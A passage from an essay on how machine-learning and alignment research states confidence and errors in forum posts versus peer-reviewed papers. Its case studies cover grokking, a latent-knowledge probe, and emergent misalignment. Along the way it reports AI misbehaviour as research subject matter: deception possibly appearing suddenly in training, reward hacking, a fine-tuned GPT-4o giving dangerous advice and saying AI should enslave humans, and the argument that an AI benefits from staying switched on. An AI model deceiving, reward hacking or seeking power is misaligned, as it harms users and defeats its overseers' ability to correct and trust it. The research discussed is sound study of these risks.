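Researchers were complaining about exaggerated claims long before the current checklist existed. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, 2018) described four bad habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics more to impress than to clarify, and using words that suggest more than the results show. Lipton and Steinhardt blamed the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and incentives that favoured quick success over careful scholarship.

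Their best-known example of speculation concerns batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing internal covariate shift. Other papers repeated this as fact, but later experiments suggested that it was probably not the reason. Error bars couldn't have exposed the problem, because the technique's measured benefits were real. As an example of a better approach, Lipton and Steinhardt pointed to a paper on dropout, another training technique. It speculated about a connection with sexual reproduction but kept this in a section labelled as motivation, a label that worked much like an epistemic status note.

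Benchmarks encourage the second habit. If a new method scores two points above the previous best, a reviewer can easily see an advance. But the authors may also have spent longer tuning the new method's settings, and the tuning may account for the whole gain. They can check by removing one change at a time, but this takes work and may leave them with less to claim.

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It found that many didn't properly support claims about the abilities they were meant to measure, and that only about 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Reviewers were therefore still accepting many papers whose scores were weak evidence of those abilities. The review doesn't show how many papers overclaimed, since a paper can describe a weak benchmark modestly.

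Reviewers do object to some exaggerations. ICLR gives newcomers a sample of a good negative review, in which the reviewer quotes a sentence from the paper and calls it an over-claim that the results don't support. The complaint is tenth in a list of eleven imprecise passages, well below the main reasons for rejection. ICLR also lets authors revise their papers during discussion with reviewers. Authors may therefore get a higher rating for significance by starting with a bold claim, which they can often soften if someone objects. If they start with a cautious claim, they may never find out that reviewers would have accepted a bolder one.

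ICLR notes that institutions use acceptance to help them award jobs, tenure and grants, and that peer review signals credibility to people who can't assess the research themselves. Acceptance means that reviewers found the evidence convincing enough and the claim interesting enough. Outsiders can't tell how much each counted, and they might take acceptance to mean that the claim is probably true.

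### A journal that asks mainly about evidence

Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) consider whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested. They are not supposed to reject a paper for lacking novelty or impact.

TMLR recognises those qualities by awarding certifications to some accepted papers. One goes to novel and significant papers that a leading conference would probably pick for a talk. Others go to outstanding surveys and to papers that mainly reproduce published work but add something, such as new baselines or analysis.

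A cautious author therefore risks less at TMLR than at a conference. At a conference, the probe team might hesitate to write that their probe detects errors only in models that were told to make them, because a reviewer could call this a minor result. At TMLR, narrowing the claim helps the paper get accepted because a narrower claim is easier to support. The paper might not earn a certification, but it would still be published.

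TMLR doesn't ask for credences either. It requires good enough evidence for each claim, so authors can meet the standard by removing speculation. That makes the remaining claims more reliable, but readers may not learn the author's best guess about what the result means for future systems. A forum author can include that guess and give it a probability, such as 30%.

### How well authors predict acceptance

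The one large set of probabilities from conference authors concerns whether their papers would be accepted, not whether their claims were true. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare...*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had submitted to NeurIPS 2021. The conference received over 9,000 papers from more than 23,000 authors. The median prediction was a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 25% of papers were accepted.

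An author who said 70% for every paper would have had an average Brier score of 0.39, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Someone who knew the usual acceptance rate and said 25% every time would have scored 0.19. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to review did somewhat better than the others, so experience with the process may help, although the invited authors probably differed in other ways too.

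The survey shows that many researchers ignored an easily available base rate when predicting what would happen to their own work. It does not show that they were nearly three times too confident in their findings, because a true and well-supported claim can be rejected as uninteresting, and reviewers often disagree about the same paper. If researchers were asked for the probability that their main claim was true, they would usually have no such base rate to check their answers against.

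Authors may be better at comparing their own papers than at predicting whether they will be accepted. Rastogi and colleagues asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. The rankings differed from the conference's decisions about a third of the time, but co-authors ranking the same papers disagreed with each other about as often. So the rankings were somewhat informative, even though authors greatly overestimated their chances of acceptance.

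In 2026, ICML asked authors with more than one submission to rank them by quality and significance, and planned to adjust the reviewers' scores to fit each author's ranking. A large adjustment could be a sign of a careless review. This may be the closest any of the three conferences comes to asking authors what they think of their own work. But a ranking can't show that an author has doubts about all their papers, and authors with only one submission don't provide a ranking.

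### What alignment papers actually report

Keivan Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, has tried to measure how alignment papers deal with uncertainty. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie argues that the usual standards of machine learning are too weak for alignment research. Most machine-learning papers try to show that a system can do something, and report its average performance. A safety researcher may need to show that a system won't do something, even when someone tries to make it, and a 99.9% success rate offers little reassurance if the remaining 0.1% includes a disaster.

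He has registered a plan to examine at least 30 alignment papers, with two people coding each one. So far he has coded ten by himself. Four are about training models with human feedback, three about red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and other safety evaluation, two about how models work internally, and one about robustness.

| What Navaie looked for | Share of the ten papers | 95% interval |
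|---|---|---|
| Substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0% | 0% to 28% |

Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in more than a token way, which suggests that this convention is well established, though Navaie notes that he set a low bar. Only the four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case results, which are the purpose of such work.

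He considers the zero for independent verification his most informative result, and writes that the practice cannot be common in alignment research. That is a strong conclusion from ten papers. The upper limit of 28% comes from a formula that, when nothing is found in *n* papers, gives

1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 28%

If the true share were that high, more than one paper in four would have been independently checked. The formula also assumes that the papers are a random sample and that the coder made no mistakes.

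What he counted is also a problem, because a paper scored only if it cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its own central claim. Other researchers usually can't replicate a result until they have read about it, so most new papers would score zero even in a field where replication was routine. To find out how often anyone checks alignment results, one would have to look at what other people published later.

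Navaie also audited eight hand-picked influential papers from 2017 to 2023, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. He scored each paper 0, 1 or 2 on eight principles he wants the field to adopt. The averages below are calculated from his averages for each research area.

| Principle | What researchers should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
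| Transparency | Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models | 0.63 |
| Full reporting | Publish failures, funding, conflicts of interest and any privileged access | 0 |
| Proportionate claims | Match the strength of each claim to measured support | 1.00 |
| Independent verification | Have outsiders try to break any major safety claim | 0.63 |
| Stewardship | Keep code and data in permanent, clearly labelled versions | 0.38 |
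| Red-teaming | Search for failures systematically and publish what turns up | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty accounting | Keep a register of assumptions, unknowns and ways the result could fail | 0 |
| Decision relevance | Say what the result does and doesn't imply for people who might act on it | 1.00 |

All eight papers scored zero for uncertainty accounting. Navaie thinks this is consistent with his pilot, because authors can admit limitations in prose without keeping a structured register. But his scoring rules give 1 point for unstructured discussion of uncertainty, so papers like most of those in the pilot should arguably have scored above zero. The audited papers may have been less candid, perhaps because several came out before NeurIPS introduced its checklist. A stricter reading of the rules could also explain the scores.

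He also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but his figures show 0.75 to 1 in three of the four areas. A score of 1 means the original team did thorough checks, so he may mean that outside checks were rare. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed with the first on about 20 of 24 scores, which suggests other people can apply the scheme. But the sample is only eight hand-picked papers, two of which are the only ones from their areas, so it can't show how alignment researchers usually behave.

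Navaie's proposed code would bring some of the forum's conventions into formal papers. He cites a LessWrong series by Nora Ammann on the philosophy of alignment research and wants to turn its ideas into rules. Authors would label conjectures, as they might in an epistemic status note. To get full marks for uncertainty accounting, they would have to name findings that could plausibly refute their claim, which is close to naming a crux. He also recommends checking how accurate researchers' forecasts are. But the code doesn't require authors to give a single credence for their main claim, so a paper could meet all eight principles and still leave readers unsure how confident its authors were in that claim.

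The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label conjectures, keep a simple list of uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest. Someone claiming that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe would need an independent replication or a hostile test by outsiders. All eight principles would apply to claims used to justify releasing a system. Researchers could withhold dangerous details with approval from a committee that included outsiders, but would have to disclose publicly that they had done so.

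Navaie expects some people to fill in the forms without doing the work. He therefore proposes random checks of published code and data, and a lottery to decide which major claims outsiders will test. An empty uncertainty register would be a warning sign. A long one might not be much better, since an author could hide their main worry among many remote possibilities. Asking for a probability beside each entry would make this harder.

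Navaie wants conferences and funders to require the code, because a laboratory that adopted it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. He also wants funders to spend perhaps 5% to 10% of their safety budgets trying to refute prominent claims. He doesn't yet know whether papers that score well on his principles are more likely to be right. To find out, he plans to compare matched papers on whether their results replicate and their errors get corrected. He then plans to have a venue, funder or laboratory try the code on one group of projects while another group continues as before.

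## What changes when the same result is written up for both readerships?

Real results that researchers have presented to both readerships are a better test than the invented probe study of how the two kinds of writing differ. The three below are about a small network that learned arithmetic, a method for finding out what language models know, and a kind of training that unexpectedly made models malicious.

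### A network that learned to add on a circle

In August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the Alignment Forum. It studied grokking, a puzzle that researchers at OpenAI had discovered in small neural networks. A network trained on simple arithmetic first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. After much more training on the same examples, it suddenly gets the others right too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues revised and extended the work in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which they presented at ICLR 2023 in the top 25% category.

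The main task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800. It learned these almost at once but needed around 10,000 passes through them before it did well on the rest.

By examining the network's weights, Nanda worked out how it did the sums. The network turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For inputs *a* and *b*, it scores each possible answer *c* by calculating

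cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the answer off by 8 totals about 1.4, while the correct answer totals 5.

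To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's calculation. When they kept only the components of the output for the five frequencies, the network's error, or loss, fell by 70%. When they blocked the ten signals that carry these frequencies from the neurons to the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

They could then look for the same method earlier in training. Deleting the five frequencies should badly damage a network that adds on the circle but hardly affect one that has memorised its answers. The damage began to rise after about 1,400 passes, and performance on unseen pairs jumped at around 9,400, so the network had made gradual progress for thousands of passes before the sudden improvement.

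### What each version told its readers

| | Nanda and Lieberum (post) | Nanda and colleagues (paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Three epistemic status notes, without probabilities | Limits of the method in the conclusion, and further doubts in an appendix |
| Relevance to AI risk | A long section, including how deception might emerge | A sentence in the introduction about reward hacking |
| Speculation | In the main text, labelled | Mostly in an appendix, labelled |
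| Failures and loose ends | An unexplained late change in the network, and a list of open questions | Settings in which grokking didn't occur |
| Earlier methods | No head-to-head test | No head-to-head test, but a contrast with progress measures derived from theory |
| Related work | Mentioned where relevant | A separate section |

Nanda, who wrote the post, put an epistemic status note on each of three sections, so that stronger and weaker claims had separate labels. He was confident in his measurements but less sure that they applied to realistic models. He felt "pretty confident" that he had fully reverse-engineered the network, and warned that his explanation of why grokking happens "could easily be totally wrong". Much of that explanation reappears in an appendix to the paper, where Nanda and colleagues write that "the evidence is only suggestive". Both are warnings not to rely on the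 explanation, but the one in the post is much harder to overlook.

The paper is more cautious about other things. In the post, Nanda took the result as support for his belief that people can understand neural networks by studying their internal mechanisms, and wrote that networks "seem to want to be understood". In the paper, he and his co-authors say it is unclear whether this approach will work on large models, or whether all of those models' sophisticated behaviour has an explanation people could understand. They also only speculate about what causes the sudden spikes in loss that sometimes occur during training. In the post, Nanda attributed these spikes to a rounding error, before adding that rounding wasn't the whole story.

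The boldest summary is in the conference abstract, which Nanda and colleagues ended by saying that they had demonstrated "that it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks", without limiting this to small ones. The arXiv abstract ends with a narrower claim about how grokking happens. "Fully" was generous even for this network, because a simple formula based on a single frequency met the team's standard of fit for only 433 of the 512 neurons. In a later review of his own post, Nanda acknowledged that the team didn't fully understand some details of the model.

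The two versions also divide the training differently. In the post, Nanda described five stages, some overlapping, in which the circular method developed rapidly at nearly the same time as the network cleared away its memorised answers. In the paper, Nanda and colleagues described three consecutive phases and put the jump in performance in the last one, after the circular method had formed. The three-phase account is easier to remember, but by their own measurements the circular method kept improving during the last phase. The post's messier account may therefore be slightly closer to the data.

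### Deception, holidays and a missing 10,000 passes

Nanda was unusually frank in the post about why he did the work. He wrote that he "was on holiday, and got extremely nerd-sniped" (he couldn't resist the puzzle), and that he thought of its relevance to alignment afterwards. Readers can take this into account when judging his arguments.

He thought that grokking itself was probably irrelevant to large language models, which rarely see the same text twice, but that the broader possibility of abilities appearing suddenly during training might matter. If deception appeared suddenly, developers might never see the clumsy early attempts that would have warned them. He called this highly speculative. He also pointed out that a deceptive model and an honest one could score equally well in training, so only their internal mechanisms would distinguish them. The arithmetic network was a harmless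 example of two mechanisms competing in this way.

A commenter, orthonormal, called the post some of the most significant alignment work of recent years. Nanda thanked them but disagreed. Someone who read only the post and the praise could have thought the work more important than Nanda did.

In the paper's introduction, Nanda and colleagues mention an earlier finding that making a model as little as 30% larger can lead it to start reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its performance is scored). They don't discuss deception in the introduction, the conclusion or the appendix on future uses. The subject area they chose when submitting to ICLR listed AI safety among its examples, so they weren't hiding their interest in safety, but a reader would have to work out the connection without much help.

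Each version also leaves out some inconvenient results. Nanda disclosed in a footnote to the post that he had trained the network for up to 50,000 passes. A second, smaller change occurred at about 43,000, and because he couldn't explain it, he analysed the network as it was before then. The paper's main text accurately states that the network was trained for 40,000 passes, but doesn't explain why that number was used.

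The paper's appendices, however, report failures that Nanda couldn't have included in August because nobody had yet run most of the experiments. With 53 in place of 113, the network didn't generalise until the team strengthened weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights and so favours simpler solutions. With 401, the team couldn't produce grokking at all. The network either generalised immediately or, with too little data, never did.

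### Who caught what

Forum readers did some of the work of reviewers. One asked why the post didn't mention deep double descent, another pattern in which a model's performance on unseen data gets worse and then better. Nanda replied that the two might be related but he wasn't convinced. The commenter orthonormal noticed that "low" should have been "high" in one sentence, reversing its meaning, and the post now has the right word. Another commenter argued that the sudden changes were an artefact of the training algorithm, but five months later added a note to the comment explaining why the argument was wrong.

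Peer review didn't remove every mistake either. In an appendix to the arXiv version, Nanda and colleagues write that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower, but then give numbers that show the opposite, with about 3,000 passes for the weakest of three settings and 20,000 for the strongest. The numbers were probably swapped, since the written claim matches the graph's caption and the post. Reviewers have less reason to check an appendix than the main argument, and the mistake may have been introduced after the review.

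### Page limits, reviewers and new experiments

The paper's main text takes up about nine pages, and the appendices bring the total to more than thirty. The page limit can therefore explain why the authors moved their speculation to the back, where some sentences from the post survive almost word for word, with "my" changed to "our". But the limit can't explain why they left out the arguments about deception, which would also have fit in an appendix. They more likely thought that ICLR's readers wouldn't want those arguments, or that the evidence was too thin.

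New experiments account for the most valuable changes. In the post, Nanda listed it as a limitation that he had studied only weight decay, and suggested that someone repeat the training from different random starting points. For the paper, the team did both:

- They trained four more networks from different starting points, and all learned the circular method.
- They varied the amount of training data and tried networks with two layers. Those that generalised used some version of the same method.
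- They replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Grokking occurred in all three runs at each of two settings.
- They tried another penalty on large weights, called ℓ1 regularisation, and grokking never occurred.

The paper gave readers good evidence about a family of networks, whereas the post gave them good evidence about only one. No epistemic status note could have supplied the additional evidence.

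The reviewers' effect is harder to identify. In his later review, Nanda wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer", although some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. He gave most of the credit to Lawrence Chan, the paper's second author, who did nearly all the work of meeting academic conventions. Chan also ran the checks on other networks. A good co-author who prepares a paper for review may improve it as much as the reviewers do.

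The main claim changed as well. In the post, Nanda's most important claim was that grokking is closely tied to phase changes, in which a network rapidly acquires an ability even when it has unlimited data. The paper covers this mostly in its appendices. Its main claim is that researchers can use a network's mechanism to measure hidden progress towards a sudden change. Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author, suggested this framing. People who read only the post would therefore have a different idea of what the team had discovered from people who read only the paper, however well each version stated its confidence.

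The paper's claim has held up fairly well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of such progress measures. Later researchers explained grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising mechanisms, and correctly predicted two related effects. But researchers still typically derive a progress measure from a fully trained network, then apply it to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues had already conceded that they couldn't predict when a sudden change would happen.

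The post's broader speculation, that phase changes are everywhere in large models, is less settled. Nanda wrote in his review that it needed much more evidence from real models and that people overrated the grokking results. He described grokking as fragile, appearing only when the training settings are just right. Readers of the paper who don't visit the forum may not know that its first author has these doubts.

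### Looking for what a model knows

The second case differs because the forum post wasn't an early draft of the paper. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, starts from the problem that a language model may say false things even if it has the information to do better. A model trained to imitate people may copy their mistakes, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. The team wanted to identify what a model treats as true from its internal activity, without using its answers or human labels.

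Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A probe assigns each statement a probability of being true, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and training adjusts the probe to minimise

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't include the correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

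*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* describes its results in the abstract as "an initial step" towards discovering what language models know. Burns made bolder claims in a forum post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, which he said was mainly conceptual and written for an alignment audience, unlike the paper. He argued that methods without human supervision would scale better than methods with it, and that researchers might be able to recover superhuman beliefs from a model's internal activity. His reasons were that networks learn useful features, that these features often have useful structure, and that truth has additional structure.

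Most of the evidence was in the paper, including the comparison with simply asking the model, while most of the argument for why the result might matter for much more capable systems was in the post. A page limit may have contributed to this division, but Burns's explanation was that he was writing for a different audience. The team didn't hide its motives from ICLR, though, and listed "AI alignment", "honesty" and "AI safety" among the paper's keywords.

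### What the critics found

Forum readers soon tested the claims. One thought a gain of 4 points was too small to justify the excitement. Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher, ran new experiments and published them in 2023 in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He found that probes pointing in random directions did quite well on some of the easier question sets, and that many different probes satisfied the consistency condition about as well as the one CCS found. High accuracy was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the method had located truth in particular. Roger's post was not peer reviewed, but it tested the claims more extensively than many reviewers have time to do.

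Later that year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generalized the objection in a preprint, *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. The formula gives a probe a perfect loss of zero whenever it assigns one statement in each pair a probability of 1 and the other 0, whichever statement gets the 1. With ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to do this, and only one of them matches the truth. Which one the method finds depends on what stands out most in the model's activity. For example, when the team added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the text, the probe often learned to detect the word instead of the answer.

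The DeepMind team had wanted something like CCS to work. In a talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, one member explained that developers may train a model to perform well without understanding how it does so, and need some way to check what the model tells them.

The team also wrote a forum post to accompany the preprint, and the forum's convention of stating probabilities clearly added information. In the preprint, they concluded that existing methods of this kind were insufficient and hypothesised that the underlying problem would persist in future ones. In the forum post, they gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment, and about 70% that the same was true of the wider family of methods.

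The lower number did not rule out work such as *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns. *Unsupervised Elicitation* introduced a different method that uses no human labels, and reported that it was competitive with training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. This doesn't show that CCS works. It also doesn't settle whether the 70% was too high, because people can check the answers in all three tests, whereas Burns originally had in mind beliefs that go beyond what people know. The DeepMind team would have to say what would count as helping directly.

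### Training on bad code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the resulting model sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The team called this emergent misalignment.

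In the most informative control, the user asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. This suggests that the effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions rather than on the code itself.

The work appeared as a LessWrong post and preprint in February 2025, a paper at ICML 2025, and an article in *Nature* in January 2026. The post consisted mainly of the preprint's abstract and introduction. The authors said there that they didn't fully understand the effect, but most of their doubts were only in the full paper. Its limitations included the small number of training sets, large differences between models that the authors couldn't explain, and simple tests that might not predict harm in practice. The formal version was more candid in this case because it was longer. Some of the authors later published a separate forum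 post listing open problems for others to work on.

The *Nature* paper reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases, compared with 20% originally. The team had extended the work to newer models, so the higher figure doesn't mean the original was wrong. Other groups, including one at OpenAI, have reproduced the effect.

Before releasing the results, the team showed researchers a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the group, reported on Twitter that the researchers found the real results highly surprising. Asking beforehand is useful because people often believe afterwards that they saw a result coming. But ratings of surprise aren't probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from them. They are better evidence that the finding was new, which conference reviewers care about, than that it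 was true.

### How far three cases can go

These cases show that forum posts aren't always more candid than papers, and that conference papers don't always leave out speculation or failed experiments. But three cases can't show how often either happens, especially since they are all prominent. They include no rejected papers or posts that never became papers, and authors may write quite differently for fewer readers.

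The cases also aren't independent. Steinhardt is an author of both the grokking paper and the one on latent knowledge, and both appeared at ICLR in the same year, so his influence may explain some of what they have in common. The forum posts were of three kinds: a full report published before the paper, an argument about what a paper might lead to, and an extract from a preprint. All three cases are experiments, and forum conventions might matter more for theoretical work or forecasts.

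A larger study could take a random sample of papers that have a matching post, remove the formatting, and ask people to rate how strongly each version states the same claim. It would also need to compare the post, the submitted paper, the reviews and the accepted version to separate reviewers' influence from the authors' own revisions. ICLR would be a good place to start, because it makes its reviews public.

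## How are errors and changes of mind published?

Forum authors who find a mistake can correct the post within minutes and note the change at the top, while conference authors usually can't change the published version. But several people have to read a conference paper before it comes out, whereas a forum post may have been checked only by its author. We would therefore expect conferences to prevent more errors and forums to correct them more openly.

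### Who checks a post?

Forum readers see only part of the criticism that alignment researchers give one another, because authors often share drafts with colleagues in private. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, said in the comments on *Review AI Alignment posts* that he gives feedback on other people's papers directly to the authors. Making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, since he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

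Anyone can comment on a published post, and its author can edit the text or add a dated note. Critics can also respond at length in a separate post, as Roger did about the latent-knowledge paper. LessWrong also holds a yearly review of older posts. Users nominate posts, cast preliminary votes to show which most need attention, and then write public reviews. Authors can review their own work, as Nanda did with his post on grokking. In the review of posts from 2021, users nominated 88 alignment posts, and the organiser hoped it would show what a proper review process for the field might look like.

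Shah doubted that it would help much. He had often found that alignment posts were confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. In his view, forum commenters weren't very good at engaging with details, and most didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper.

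Another commenter replied that reviewers can help even if they make more mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. Suppose an author misses 30% of the flaws in an argument and a weaker reasoner misses 60%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 18% of the flaws. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. He may be right, because forum readers and authors share many assumptions, and both are likely to miss flaws in those assumptions.

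High karma doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. An author on the EA Forum picked 20 of its high-karma posts at random and guessed that about 30% of such posts had significant reasoning problems, with a 90% interval from 10% to 50%. This was one person's judgement of a sister site that covers more than alignment, and the author called the sample tiny. If six of the 20 posts had problems, sampling luck alone would give a range of about 16% to 48%. The stated interval is only slightly wider, so it leaves very little room for careful readers to disagree about what counts as a significant problem.

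### The case for peer review

David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest total in the table of Carlsmith's reviewers, defended conventional peer review in a 2023 essay. Most readers can't check a specialised paper, so he thinks someone who can should check it before publication. Journal editors choose reviewers with a record in the subject and hide their names so that the reviewers can be frank. Editors can refuse to publish a paper until its author deals with the reviewers' objections. Forum commenters decide for themselves which posts to comment on, and they can't block publication. Thorstad estimated that his average blog post took four hours to write and his average paper four months.

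Thorstad was also unhappy with the way Open Philanthropy commissions reviews. Its reviewers know that the author will learn who they are, and that Open Philanthropy, which pays them, will almost certainly publish the report anyway. This gives them a reason to be tactful. Thorstad disagreed sharply with Carlsmith in one of these reviews, so the arrangement doesn't deter every critic, but it may have softened reviews by people who depend more on Open Philanthropy's goodwill.

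Thorstad cited a survey in which 89% of researchers said that peer review had improved their last published paper. He also cited studies showing that economics papers and medical grants with better reviews were later cited more. These studies are evidence that reviewers can recognise work other researchers will use, but weaker evidence that they can recognise true claims, since some heavily cited papers turn out to be wrong.

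One author who had received criticism from both peer reviewers and online readers replied that neither kind was better in every respect. The author later thought that the strongest objection to their paper had come from readers on LessWrong and Twitter, and that the peer reviewers had missed it.

### Giving the same paper to two committees

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 measured how much a paper's acceptance depended on who reviewed it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they copied a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy to a separate committee. The committees didn't know about the experiment. When the first reviews went out, 882 of the copied papers were still under consideration.

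| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected, or authors withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A rejected, or authors withdrew | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23.0%. Between them they made 401 acceptances, and the other committee rejected the paper in 50.6% of them. So if NeurIPS had repeated its review with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have changed.

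For comparison, suppose each committee had accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery, which was their average rate. They would have disagreed about

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35.1%

of the papers. The real committees were about a third of the way from a lottery to perfect agreement. They did worst at choosing papers to highlight with a talk or a "spotlight". One picked 29 and the other 25, but they had only three in common.

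The results were close to those of a smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014, when committees disagreed about 25.9% of 166 papers. The conference had therefore grown without making its decisions noticeably more arbitrary. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in ICLR's decisions from 2017 to 2025 without a new experiment, checks its method against both NeurIPS figures. In the closest match, its simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones did in 2021.

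Most of these disagreements weren't about errors. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers responsible for the 203 papers what had happened, and heard back about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in just 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

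Sometimes, though, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, about 1% of the 401 acceptances, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. The true share of accepted papers with such flaws is higher if both committees sometimes missed the same one, and the experiment can't show how often that happened.

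The experiment probably exaggerated the disagreement slightly, because authors knew that they had two chances and some replied carefully only to the committee that seemed more favourable. In 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the better scores. Even so, a rejection is weak evidence that a paper contains a mistake, and an acceptance doesn't guarantee that it has none.

### Correcting a paper after acceptance

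A journal's editors can print a correction or retract a paper. According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the big machine-learning conferences have no permanent editorial board to do this, and generally no way to attach a correction. They can't force authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake.

One of their examples matters to alignment research. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published a formula for how far a model's output shifts when one generates several answers and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a system exploits a reward model's flaws. The formula later turned out to give only a loose upper bound. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had checked whether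 the correct calculation would change those researchers' findings.

Critics can publish elsewhere, but fewer people may notice. A critique in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal, had received 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticized. Another researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because the new method's inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He reported this on Twitter but never wrote it up because he thought other researchers wouldn't value the publication.

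Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Submissions would have to challenge an important claim in an influential paper, with evidence that reviewers could check. The original authors would have a chance to respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. Reviewers on the main track are often indifferent to the older work being challenged, or have ties to it. A separate track could use different standards, as NeurIPS did when it created a track for datasets.

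Such a track could attract petty or hostile submissions. Refutations can also be wrong. For example, critics of one method for defending image classifiers against attack revised their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Expert review would help with both problems, but the consistency experiment suggests it would do so unevenly.

The proposal's evidence is mostly anecdotal, as it acknowledges, and several of its examples are disputes its authors took part in. It doesn't estimate how many published papers need correcting. Its description of the gap is still convincing because it rests mainly on procedures that conferences lack.

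### Turner's power-seeking theorem

The history of one theorem shows this gap from the author's side. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove part of the familiar AI risk argument that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from staying switched on and keeping its options open.

They studied idealised agents that always choose the best possible actions for a given reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the agent's world. Turner's companion forum post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives a simple example. An agent can eat candy now and stay in that state forever, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of *n* such numbers is on average

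*n* / (*n* + 1)

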